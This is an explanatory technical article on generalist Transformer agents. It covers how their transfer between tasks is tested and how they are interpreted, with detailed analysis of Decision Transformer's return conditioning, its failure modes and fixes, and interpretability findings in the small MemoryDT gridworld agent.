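# Generalist Transformer agents: how far they transfer between tasks and why they are hard to interpret

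## What a generalist Transformer agent is and how its generalisation is tested

A generalist Transformer agent is a single neural network that chooses actions in many different tasks, such as playing video games or doing household chores with a robot arm. It uses the Transformer, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and picks actions much as they write text, by predicting the next item in a sequence. Early examples are Decision Transformer (2021), which picks actions to match a requested score, and Gato (2022), which used one network for games, robotics and conversation. Researchers study how far such an agent's skills transfer to tasks it wasn't trained on, and whether they can tell from its internal workings why it chose an action. A robot arm with a camera and the instruction "put the cup on the shelf" can illustrate most of the terms used for both questions.

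### Policies, rewards and recorded attempts

Several times a second, the arm's controller receives an observation, here a camera image and the joint angles. It then outputs an action, here a small movement of the arm and a command to open or close the gripper. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In these agents the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output.

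Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, write the policy as π(a | o, l), the probability of action a given recent observations o and a language instruction l. They define a task by a range of starting situations, an instruction, and a success function that scores the whole attempt 1 or 0. If the task is to put the cup on the shelf, the function gives 1 if the cup ends up standing there.

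That 1 or 0 is a very sparse reward. A video game usually gives rewards more often, as points. The sum of the rewards in one attempt is called the return, and the record of the attempt (observations, actions and rewards in order) is called a trajectory.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy attempts the task itself, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high returns more probable. With a real robot arm, this takes thousands of attempts and breaks many cups. Offline reinforcement learning avoids the breakage by learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The algorithm still uses the rewards to favour actions that worked, but it cannot try actions that are missing from the recordings. If no trajectory shows the arm grasping a cup by the handle, the data contain no evidence on whether that grasp succeeds.

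Behaviour cloning is simpler still and ignores rewards. A person steers the arm through the task a hundred times, and the network is trained to output the action recorded for each observation. In the filtered version, engineers first discard the worse attempts. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a cloned policy inherits the uneven skill of its demonstrators, while reinforcement learning can fit a policy too closely to the reward and environment it trained with. Cloned policies can also drift. A small error moves the gripper somewhere no demonstrator had moved it, and because the policy has no example to follow there, the next error tends to be larger.

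### From a sequence of tokens to an action

A Transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. For the cup robot, the sequence might contain a few hundred patches of the camera image, the words of the instruction, the joint angles and perhaps the last few actions. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer.

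In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already at each position. This running total is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the network communicate. The numbers computed along the way are called activations.

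Attention itself is a weighted average. Every position produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The network compares the query of one position with the keys of the others, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and averages the values with those weights:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax is the function that converts scores to weights. Suppose the model compares the position about to produce an action with three others, and the scaled scores are 2 for a patch showing the cup, 1 for the word "shelf" and 0 for a patch of wall. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so most of the information that position receives comes from the cup patch. A layer runs many such computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned parameters.

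After the last layer the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. To make this a policy, engineers turn actions into tokens as well. They might cut the range of sideways movement, from 5 cm left to 5 cm right, into 256 steps and give each step its own token. An arm command with seven numbers then becomes seven tokens. Training minimises

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | Xₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, aₜ is the recorded action at step t and Xₜ is the sequence that precedes it. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, Xₜ consists of image patches followed by the instruction. The loss for a single token is small when the network gave the recorded one a high probability (0.11 at a probability of 0.9) and large when it did not (4.6 at 0.01). This is behaviour cloning in the form of next-token prediction. When the trained policy runs, the network produces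 the action tokens, the arm moves, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats. Some newer robot models leave the final step to an action expert, a smaller attached network that produces the motor commands.

The formula contains nothing specific to cups, so engineers can add trajectories involving drawers, towels or Atari games and train on all of them with the same loss. This is the main attraction of the approach.

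### One recipe or one set of weights

People use "general" for two different achievements. The first is a general training method, where one architecture and training procedure work on many tasks but each task gets a newly trained network. Luo and colleagues give the example of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that used one configuration on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model and policy for each. The second is a general network, which performs many tasks with the same weights, as Gato did.

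A network can perform many tasks with the same weights and still fail on a new one, so Luo and colleagues treat transfer to an unseen game as a separate test. They also cite experiments in which an Atari policy failed when only the mode of a familiar game changed.

### Five tests of generalisation

Claims that an agent "generalises" can rest on any of the following tests, which differ a great deal in difficulty.

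1. *Many training tasks with one set of weights.* Engineers train one network to put the cup on the shelf, open a drawer and fold a towel, and then test it on the same chores. Success shows that the tasks fit together in one network. A comparison with a network trained on the cup alone shows whether the other chores helped (positive transfer) or got in the way (negative transfer). No new task is involved.

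2. *New objects or starting positions in a trained task.* The robot still has to put a cup on a shelf, but the cup is now blue, or taller, or at the far end of the table.

3. *A new task after fine-tuning.* The robot has never hung a cup on a hook. It gets fifty demonstrations and some further training. The fair comparison is a fresh network trained on the same fifty demonstrations, since any advantage over it must come from the earlier tasks.

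4. *A new task zero-shot.* The instruction is "hang the cup on the hook", and the network has had no training on examples of this. If it has already learned to pick up cups and to hang towels on hooks, success would be compositional generalisation: two skills learned separately and combined for the first time.

5. *A new embodiment.* The cup and shelf stay the same, but the arm has a different number of joints, or a hand with fingers in place of a gripper. The same action tokens may now produce a different movement, so recognising the cup is no longer enough.

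As of August 2025, transfer to new robot bodies was still largely unsolved. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), a survey, listed several models that worked well on some unseen robots, but concluded that no one had achieved transfer between robots with different configurations, particularly different numbers of joints. The survey predates the robot models of 2026.

Gao and colleagues sort changes within a trained task more finely, by what differs for the policy. A change is visual if the starting image differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would now have to act differently. One change can be several of these. Painting the cup blue is only visual, while moving it is both visual and behavioural, since the arm has to reach somewhere else. Changing the instruction to "Put the blue thing on the shelf" is semantic. They list 22 kinds of change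 under these headings, including new verbs and new robots.

The sorting matters because success at one kind of change predicts little about success at another. Gao and colleagues ran 885 trials on a real robot arm with three open vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions. The models struggled with most kinds of change. Across models, scores on different purely visual changes had an average correlation of 0.84, but the average between categories was 0.02. These figures are rough because there were so few models, but they are a reason to distrust a single "generalisation score".

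The boundary between a changed scene and a new task is partly a convention. Gao and colleagues define a task to include its range of starting situations, so moving the cup outside that range creates a new task. In looser use, a task is new when its goal or the motion it requires is missing from the training data, though some new tasks are closer to the training data than others. Zhang and colleagues trained a robot model on one set of simulated tasks and tested it on 23 others. Of these, 13 shared some kinds of object or action with the training tasks and 10 shared neither, so success on the 13 is weaker evidence of transfer than success on the 10.

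An agent can also use demonstrations without changing its weights. Luo and colleagues describe REGENT, which looks up recorded examples from an unseen game while it plays. The agent gets help with the new game even though it isn't fine-tuned on it, so a fair report has to state what it was given.

### What it means to interpret such a network

A test of generalisation shows what the arm does. Interpretability research examines what the network computed to produce that behaviour, for example whether its activations contain the position of the cup and whether that information determined where the arm went. Researchers commonly address the first question with methods that find correlations and the second with methods that test causes.

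The most familiar correlational method is the attention map. Researchers draw the attention weights from the action position to the image patches as a heat map over the camera picture. A linear probe tests whether the model's activations contain a particular fact. Researchers record activations from many moments, label each moment "cup in gripper" or "gripper empty", and train a simple model to distinguish them. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the information is present. Barez and colleagues stress that the policy may still not use it. They also recommend training the same probe on random labels to check that the probe has not merely memorised its examples.

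Researchers test causes by changing something and observing the result. In ablation, they remove a component, for example by setting the output of one attention head to zero, and check whether the arm still reaches the cup. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two problems with ablation. Setting an output to zero can produce activations that never occur in normal operation, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. If two heads carry the same information, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant.

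Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations in one run with those from another. Suppose a cup stands on the left in one recording and on the right in another. Researchers run the network on the first recording but, at one layer, insert the activations from the second. If the arm now reaches to the right, the inserted activations carried information about the cup's position that the network uses. Researchers measure the effect by comparing an output, such as the direction of movement, with and without the replacement.

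Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector might be the average difference between activations during fast and slow movements. If adding it makes the arm speed up, that direction influences speed. Barez and colleagues warn that such a vector may alter several things at once and may fail on another task, so a successful intervention is evidence that the vector influences behaviour but doesn't fully explain the mechanism.

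*WorldGuide* (2026) presents maps in which a robot model's attention peaks where the gripper touches a stapler or a switch, and offers them as an explanation of why the model generalises across scenes. The maps do not establish this. An attention weight measures how much of a position's value enters the average, but not what that value contains. After a few layers, the vector at a "cup" patch also holds information from elsewhere in the image. Later layers may not use what they receive from that patch, or the same information may reach the action by another route. Kadem and Zheng report that researchers working on language models have drastically altered attention patterns without changing the prediction, and have removed highly attended tokens with little effect.

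Zhang and colleagues tried a causal alternative to attention maps on π0.5, a vision-language-action model. They blurred random parts of the camera images, measured how far the predicted action moved, and credited the change to the blurred regions. They then altered only the irrelevant background, in three ways, and checked whether changes in the resulting importance map tracked changes in the action. Attention maps tracked the action less closely, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.64, compared with 0.64 to 0.78 for their method. But their method is slower, taking about 5 seconds per moment, while one ordinary prediction takes 0.08 seconds.

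An agent is harder to study than a single prediction because each action changes what the camera sees next. Zhang and colleagues computed their maps on recorded episodes to exclude this effect. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues for intervening during the attempt instead, because a small change in one action can lead to a dropped cup or be corrected a moment later.

Single neurons are often a poor choice of what to measure or alter with any of these methods, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They name each feature, perhaps "gripper closing", by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and then ablate it or steer with it to find out whether the policy depends on it.

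## Decision Transformer: choosing actions by asking for a return

Decision Transformer trains a network on recorded attempts of mixed quality. The network learns which actions went with high scores and which with low ones, and the user then asks for a high score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed the method as a replacement for conventional reinforcement learning algorithms, many of which depend on a value function.

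A value function Q(s, a) estimates the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Algorithms usually learn it by bootstrapping, which means computing the estimate for one step from the estimates for the next:

Q(s, a) ← r + max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. When trained offline, the algorithm may overestimate the value of an action that is absent from the recordings, and the error spreads back to earlier states. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the main method compared with Decision Transformer in the experiments below, counters this by biasing its estimates downward. Decision Transformer is behaviour cloning with one extra input, and it has no value function.

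### How the network learns and acts

The extra input is the return-to-go, the total reward still to come. Suppose a recorded game lasts four steps and pays 0, 2, 0 and 3 points. The returns-to-go are then 5, 5, 3 and 3. Chen and colleagues write each trajectory as a repeating triple of return-to-go, state and action:

(R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T)

The network receives the last K steps as 3K tokens, with one token each for the return, state and action at every step. Separate linear layers turn returns, states and actions into vectors of the same length. For Atari games, a small image-processing network converts the screen into the state vector. The model also adds a learned vector for the time step, which is the same for all three tokens from that step.

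A Transformer then processes the sequence under a causal mask, which lets each position draw information only from itself and earlier positions. The network predicts action aₜ at the position of sₜ, where R̂ₜ and sₜ are visible but aₜ is not. For discrete actions such as joystick moves, training minimises

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | R̂ₜ₋ₖ₊₁, sₜ₋ₖ₊₁, aₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, R̂ₜ, sₜ)

where k is the context length K. This is the cloning loss from the previous section with returns-to-go added to the sequence. For continuous actions such as joint torques, Chen and colleagues use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action. They also tried training the network to predict states and returns, but it didn't improve performance.

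When the trained network plays, nobody knows the future rewards, so the user supplies a target in their place:

1. The user sets a target return, say 8, and the game supplies the first state.
2. The network outputs an action and the game carries it out.
3. If the action earns 2 points, the program subtracts them, and the next return-to-go token is 6.
4. The program adds the new state to the sequence, drops anything older than K steps, and repeats until the game ends.

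### The shortest-path example

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle in which the agent must reach a goal node on a fixed directed graph in as few moves as possible. It receives a reward of −1 at every node except the goal, where the reward is 0. A recorded walk from A through D and B to the goal therefore has returns-to-go of −3, −2, −1 and 0, each the negative of the number of moves left.

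The training data were 1,000 random walks of 10 steps on a graph with 20 nodes, and some walks happened to reach the goal quickly. To request the shortest path after training, a user would need to know its length. Chen and colleagues avoided this by having the network also predict the return-to-go, and they favoured short paths by multiplying the predicted probability of a path of k moves by (11 − k)¹⁰. A path of 3 moves gets about 110 times the weight of a path of 6 moves, so the program usually chooses the shorter path even if its predicted probability is fifty times lower. A length with a predicted probability of zero stays at zero after the weighting.

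The generated paths were close to the shortest possible. Many copied part of a recorded walk, but 15.8% did not appear in any single walk and joined pieces of several. The other experiments did not use the tilt and had a target set by hand.

### Atari, simulated bodies and a locked door

For Atari, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 recorded steps per game, 1% of the data an earlier game-playing network had gathered during training. They ran each experiment three times. In the table, random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. "Cloning" is the same Transformer without returns-to-go, trained either on all the data or only on the 10% from the highest-scoring playthroughs.

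| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning, all data | Cloning, best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Asking for a return helped somewhat in Pong and a great deal in Breakout, though the Breakout runs varied widely (±97.5). It made little difference in the other two games. Filtering did badly, probably because the best 10% of the data is only 50,000 steps. Shortening the context from 30 steps to one reduced the Breakout score to 73.9.

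The second set of experiments used OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments, with recordings from a benchmark named D4RL. The agent controls the joints of a simulated body (HalfCheetah, Hopper or Walker) and has to make it run. Each body has three datasets:

- "medium", a million steps by a policy about a third as good as an expert
- "medium-replay", everything that such a policy did while it was learning
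- "medium-expert", the medium data plus a million expert steps

With 100 as expert level, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine datasets, CQL 63.9 and plain cloning 46.4.

Filtering worked well on the medium and medium-replay data. Across these datasets, including those for a fourth task in which an arm reaches for a target, cloning the best 10% averaged 56.7. Decision Transformer's listed scores average 54.9, although the paper prints the average as 56.1. Chen and colleagues object that filtering isn't realistic because one can find the right percentage only by testing policies in the environment. That is fair, but Decision Transformer has a similar setting, its target return. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that choosing this return can add considerably to the tuning when nobody knows a suitable value.

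Key-to-Door tests whether an agent can connect a reward with something it did much earlier. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and reaches a room with a door. It gets a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. Trained on 1,000 trajectories of random actions, Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time, and cloning only the successful trajectories reached 69.9%. With 10,000 trajectories, the figures were 94.6% and 95.1%. CQL stayed near 13%, because bootstrapping has to carry the reward back through the empty room one step at a time, whereas return-to-go and filtering both label every step with the final outcome.

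Chen and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and each simulated body, often with its own context length and target return, and did not test transfer to new tasks. Decision Transformer was the template for generalist agents but was not itself a generalist. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) accordingly classes it as conditional behaviour cloning and lists Multi-Game Decision Transformer and Gato separately, under generalisation.

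### How closely the score follows the request

If the network has learned what the return-to-go means, it should get a middling score when asked for one. Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between the return they requested and the return the agent achieved in every task they tested, with an almost perfect match in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, the agent could exceed the best score in its training data when they asked for a higher one.

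Later tests were less favourable. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the achieved return follows the target up to about the best return in the data, then drops sharply. This drop matters because users generally start with a target above the theoretical maximum, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026). In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several variants of Decision Transformer over a range of targets and found large gaps between the requested and achieved returns. In HalfCheetah, one of the tasks where the two had matched almost perfectly in 2021, the achieved return hardly changed with the target.

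The requested return has weak control over the score partly because the network is trained to predict the actions in its data, which it can often do from the state and history alone. But even a network that fits the data perfectly can choose bad actions, for two reasons.

### Luck

Suppose a player can take a safe action that always returns 5, or a gamble that returns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The recordings contain 500 attempts of each kind. All the safe attempts returned 5, while about 50 gambles returned 10 and about 450 returned 0.

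A user who wants the best result asks for a return of 10. Every recorded attempt that returned 10 was a gamble, so the network chooses the gamble. The gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, an average of 1, while the safe action returns 5.

A formula from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gives the same answer. With unlimited data, the network's probability for action a is

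π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

where β is the policy that produced the recordings and R the requested return. For the gamble this is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The mistake lies in P(R | s, a). It measures how often an action led to exactly the requested return, and ignores what happened the rest of the time. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, a high request favours actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high average.

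In this example the user could avoid the problem by asking for 5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give another example in which no request works. In a version with round numbers, action A wins 90% of the time and action B wins 10%, but the recorded player chose B in 900 of 1,000 games. The data therefore contain 90 wins with each action. When asked for a win, the network picks each action half the time and wins 50% of its games, though always choosing A would win 90%.

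More data of the same kind would contain the same proportions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested whether more data helps in 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. Return conditioning did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000. The paper also notes that the problem is hard to see on the usual benchmarks, because Atari games and simulated bodies are nearly deterministic.

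### Stitching

The second problem arises even without any randomness. Suppose the data contain three trips:

- start → bridge → swamp, return 2
- start → hut, return 3
- forest → bridge → castle, return 10

An agent at the start should walk to the bridge and then to the castle, for a return of 10. No recorded trip took this route, but the first and third together show that it's possible.

Bootstrapping finds the route because the third trip gives the bridge a value of 10 and the first shows that the bridge is one step from the start, so walking to the bridge is also worth 10. Decision Transformer instead labels each step with the return of the trip it belongs to, so the step from the start to the bridge is labeled 2 and the step to the hut is labeled 3. The agent goes to the hut when asked for a return of 3. A target of 10 never appeared at the start in the training data, so if asked for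 10 there, the agent makes a choice that depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Even if the network reaches the bridge, it can still head for the swamp, because its input includes the trip so far, and every trip in the data that began "start → bridge" went on to the swamp.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point that moves around a walled area. Some recorded trajectories went from the start to a place near the goal and continued past it, while others began elsewhere and reached the goal. A small return-conditioned network that received only the current position joined the two kinds of trajectory almost as well as the value-based methods did. Decision Transformer, which received the history, failed completely. When they added a third set that led away from the start in another direction, the small network failed too.

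The 15.8% of original routes in the shortest-path example is consistent with this, because the program chose a new return-to-go at every node and could raise its target when it reached a good one. Also, how a random walk reached a node has no bearing on where it goes next, so the history contains little that could mislead the network. Recordings of people or trained policies usually lack this property.

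### When asking for a return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a guarantee that rests on three conditions:

1. Coverage: from every starting state, the recorded policy achieves the requested return with probability at least α.
2. Near determinism: each action has one usual reward and one usual next state, and something else happens with probability at most ε.
3. Consistency: the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

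If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an attempt lasts H steps, then with unlimited data the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

In a deterministic task ε is 0, so the agent delivers the return the user asks for, provided that the data cover it. If the user asks for the best possible return, the policy is optimal. The guarantee weakens quickly when the task is not deterministic. In the gamble, with payoffs divided by 10 to fit the scale, ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1, which gives a bound of 2.2. That bound is uninformative because no return can exceed 1. The trip to the castle fails the coverage condition because no recorded trip from the start returned 10, so α is 0.

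Coverage is also the hard condition to meet when data are limited. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task with only four states in which learning to prefer the better first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recordings, where H is the number of steps in an attempt. With 20 steps, that's ten billion. A value-based method needs recordings of each step, but these can come from different attempts.

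Their D4RL experiments are consistent with this. Value-based methods did far better than either form of return conditioning in simulated ant mazes, which require combining pieces of wandering trajectories. But Decision Transformer scored highest on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, where the only data were 25 human demonstrations that were good but covered few situations.

### Repairs

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, addresses the luck problem by changing the label. It trains a network to sort trajectories into groups, favouring groupings that help predict the player's actions and penalising those that help predict what the environment does next. Winning and losing gambles differ only by luck, so they end up in the same group. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of its group. In the example above, every gamble is labelled 1 and every safe attempt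 5, so asking for the highest label selects the safe action.

On a similar gambling task where the best action always pays 1, ESPER scored 1.0 and ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02. On 2048, ESPER won 81% of games and ordinary return conditioning won 57%. But ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings.

The size of the 2048 gain is also uncertain. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.93 for an ordinary Decision Transformer on the same dataset. That version always takes the most probable action, so it plays the better move every time, even when it gives that move only a slightly higher probability. This may explain part of the difference.

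Most fixes for the stitching problem bring back a value function. Q-learning Decision Transformer uses one to relabel the data, so the step from the start to the bridge is labelled 10 instead of 2. Elastic Decision Transformer instead varies the context length so the network can drop a misleading history. Other methods train the policy directly towards actions that score highly under a value function. Yang and Zhang found that these methods often reach good peak scores but lose control over the return, because they push towards the best action whatever return the user asked for.

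Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-Align DT, tries to match results to the requested return while keeping scores high. During training, it raises or lowers the requested return by a random amount and compares the two resulting actions. If the request went up but the value function gives the new action a lower value, training adds a penalty equal to the difference between the two values. On D4RL, this improved the match between request and result while keeping scores competitive. It also let one network run at chosen speeds in HalfCheetah without training on that task. This is a modest form of zero-shot transfer because the original reward is mostly for speed, so a middling return already implies a middling speed.

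Wang and colleagues changed how the return enters the network. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is a reward the agent has already received, so in a standard task only the latest return-to-go is informative about the future. They removed all returns from the token sequence and used the latest one to adjust the final vector before the network outputs an action. The average score over the nine D4RL datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6, with nearly half of the gain coming from Hopper medium. They attribute the improvement to attention no longer going to redundant tokens, and support this with attention maps. But masking the old returns without changing the rest of the design hardly affected scores, so the new way of feeding in the return probably matters more than removing the old ones.

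### Is it better than copying the best attempts?

Filtered behaviour cloning performed about as well as Decision Transformer in the original D4RL and Key-to-Door experiments, so it was unclear what the Transformer and the return-to-go contributed.

The Transformer seems to contribute little to Decision Transformer's results on D4RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes RvS, a method that conditions a small, ordinary network on the return. RvS matched Decision Transformer on most of the running tasks with a fraction of the parameters.

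*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared Decision Transformer with CQL and plain cloning. With the normal D4RL rewards, CQL scored 83.6 and Decision Transformer 77.5. Decision Transformer had scored higher in the 2021 comparison, but Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from an earlier paper. When Bhargava and colleagues withheld all rewards until the last step of each attempt, CQL's score fell to 40.8 and Decision Transformer's only to 76.6. They concluded that Decision Transformer is the better choice when rewards are sparse and the data are poor, and CQL when poor data come from a highly random environment.

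In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the sparse-reward experiments and added the missing comparison, behavior cloning on filtered data. For D4RL, they kept the best 10% of trajectories. For Robomimic, where a simulated arm lifts a cube or moves a can, they kept the successful attempts. They then trained a small two-layer network to imitate the remaining trajectories, and trained a Decision Transformer on the same filtered data.

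| Sparse-reward benchmark | Plain cloning | CQL | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning | Filtered Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, average score | 38.7 | 40.8 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Robomimic, success rate | 45% | 30% | 86% | 89% | 91% |

Filtered cloning won on seven of the nine D4RL datasets and on both Robomimic tasks. The average gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so it is safer to call the results a tie. However, its small network had about half the parameters and trained in a third of the time.

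Omori and colleagues explain the result with a thought experiment. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, the return-to-go indicates only whether an attempt was good or bad. A network that is always asked for a good attempt should then behave much like one trained only on the good attempts. For dense rewards, they rely on earlier studies, in which value-based methods usually perform better, and they ask whether Decision Transformer is ever preferable for robot tasks with direct access to positions and joint angles.

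There are still some reasons to prefer Decision Transformer to filtered cloning. On D4RL, it did slightly worse when its training data was filtered, which suggests that it learns something from the bad attempts that filtered cloning throws away. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had predicted such a benefit in theory, but with a function that is harder to learn. One network can also perform at several levels, at least where it follows the requested return. The idea of labelling mixed data instead of discarding it is still used in 2026 robot models such as π0.7, which put quality labels in their prompts.

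The 2025 experiments also made little use of the Transformer's ability to draw on earlier steps. On Robomimic, Omori and colleagues followed Bhargava and colleagues in using a context of one step. Neither the simulated bodies nor the arm tasks required the network to interpret images. Omori and colleagues did not repeat the 2021 Atari experiments, in which Decision Transformer beat every filtered version of cloning in three of the four games. Those experiments used images, a context of 30 steps or more, and little data.

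## MemoryDT: what was found inside a small Decision Transformer

In 2023 the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom, later joined by Jay Bailey, began studying the internals of Decision Transformers small enough to inspect almost completely. Their agents act in gridworlds, simulated rooms divided into squares, where they can turn left, turn right or step forward. These worlds have so few possible situations that a researcher can list most of them and check the network's response to each.

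### One layer and two attention heads

Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, started with a task set in a room where balls move at random. The agent earns up to 1 for reaching a green goal square and −1 for walking into a ball or a wall, which ends the attempt. Bloom trained a conventional reinforcement learning agent on this task, recorded its attempts while it learned, and trained Decision Transformers of several sizes on the recordings. The most reliable of these had a single layer with two attention heads and an MLP. Its only inputs were the requested return and the current view.

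When Bloom asked for a return of 0.90, the agent avoided the balls and went to the goal. At 0, it avoided both the balls and the goal and survived until time ran out. At −1, it kept away from the goal and no longer avoided the balls. It still avoided walls, even though hitting one would also have earned −1. The agent matched low positive requests poorly. When asked for about 0.3, it tended to earn closer to 0.8, which Bloom attributed to the much larger number of recordings with returns near 0.8.

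Bloom then ablated the components one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average. Without head 1, an agent asked for 0.90 walked into balls. Without head 0, an agent asked for −1 entered the goal square when it approached from above, and without the MLP it did so when it approached from the left. Goal avoidance therefore depended on different components for different directions of approach.

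Obstacle avoidance allowed a closer explanation. Bloom had left out the layers that normally rescale activations, so most contributions to an action's score simply add up. The network received the contents of each square as code numbers, including one for the object and one for its colour. For the square directly ahead, the learned weights favoured "forward" over "right" by

0.27 × object code − 0.742 × colour code

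| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Push towards "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Ball | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This direct path from view to action strongly discourages walking into walls but barely discourages walking into balls. Head 1 compensates by changing what it attends to. When the square ahead is empty, it attends to the return token, and a high requested return makes the agent more likely to move forward. When something is in the way, head 1 attends to the view instead, which removes this effect and makes moving forward less likely.

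The code numbers are arbitrary labels, but the network received them as quantities, so the value for a ball was three quarters of the value for a goal. Early versions of the agent also avoided the goal square, and Bloom traced this to the numbering.

Bloom called the analysis a proof of concept and had chosen training settings that favoured an interpretable network. Bloom and some readers were surprised at how neatly the behaviours separated into components, and Bloom saw no strong reason to expect the same separation in larger models.

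### A task that requires memory

The first agent could act on the current view alone. For the next one, Bloom chose a task in which the agent has to use something it saw earlier. The agent starts beside a key or a ball, which serves as the instruction. Another key and ball are at the far end of a corridor, one on each side, and the agent gets a reward for walking to the one that matches. It usually takes four steps forward before turning left or right, and by then the instruction is out of view.

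*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (Bloom, 2023) introduced MemoryDT, a Decision Transformer with three layers, eight attention heads per layer, a context of nine time steps and over a million parameters. Bloom trained it on 24,000 episodes from a conventional agent that had learned the task. In two thirds of these episodes, the agent chose its actions much more randomly than usual, so the data included many failures. MemoryDT learned to walk to the matching object when given a target return of about 0.9 and to the wrong one when given a target of 0.

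The one exception was that MemoryDT was almost undecided at the turn when the instruction was a key, the key at the end was on the left and the request was high. When Bloom let it continue with its top-ranked actions, it turned around until the instruction came back into view, then turned to the key and collected the reward. With a request of 0 in the same layout, it turned towards the ball with 88% probability, so the network had enough information to distinguish the targets, and Bloom could not explain why it was almost undecided when the request was high.

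### How the network represents the instruction

MemoryDT sees a field of 7 by 7 squares, and each square has 20 possible properties, such as "contains a key" or "is green". Every combination of property and square has its own learned vector of 256 numbers. The token for an observation is the sum of the vectors for whatever is present:

O = Σ I(x, y, c) · f(x, y, c)

Here f(x, y, c) is the vector for property c at column x and row y, and I is 1 if that property is present and 0 otherwise. For example, a key just to the agent's left adds the vector for "key at (2,6)".

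A sum like this can't solve the task by itself, so the later layers have to combine the instruction with the layout. The agent should go left in two cases (key instruction with the key on the left, ball instruction with the ball on the left) and right in the other two. Any score that adds one number for the instruction and another for the layout has the same total over the two left cases as over the two right cases, so it can't be positive for both left cases and negative for both right cases.

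*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) compared the directions of the learned vectors. Vectors for a key and a ball on the same square often pointed in nearly opposite directions, perhaps because the two objects can never both be there. Vectors for objects that appear together, such as the key and ball of one target layout, tended to point the same way.

Some clusters needed another explanation. The network had learned similar vectors for "key at (2,6)", "key at (0,5)" and "key at (4,2)", although these squares are far apart. The agent's view turns with it, so the same instruction appears at these squares when the agent is at the starting position, after it makes an early turn, and when it looks back from the end of the corridor.

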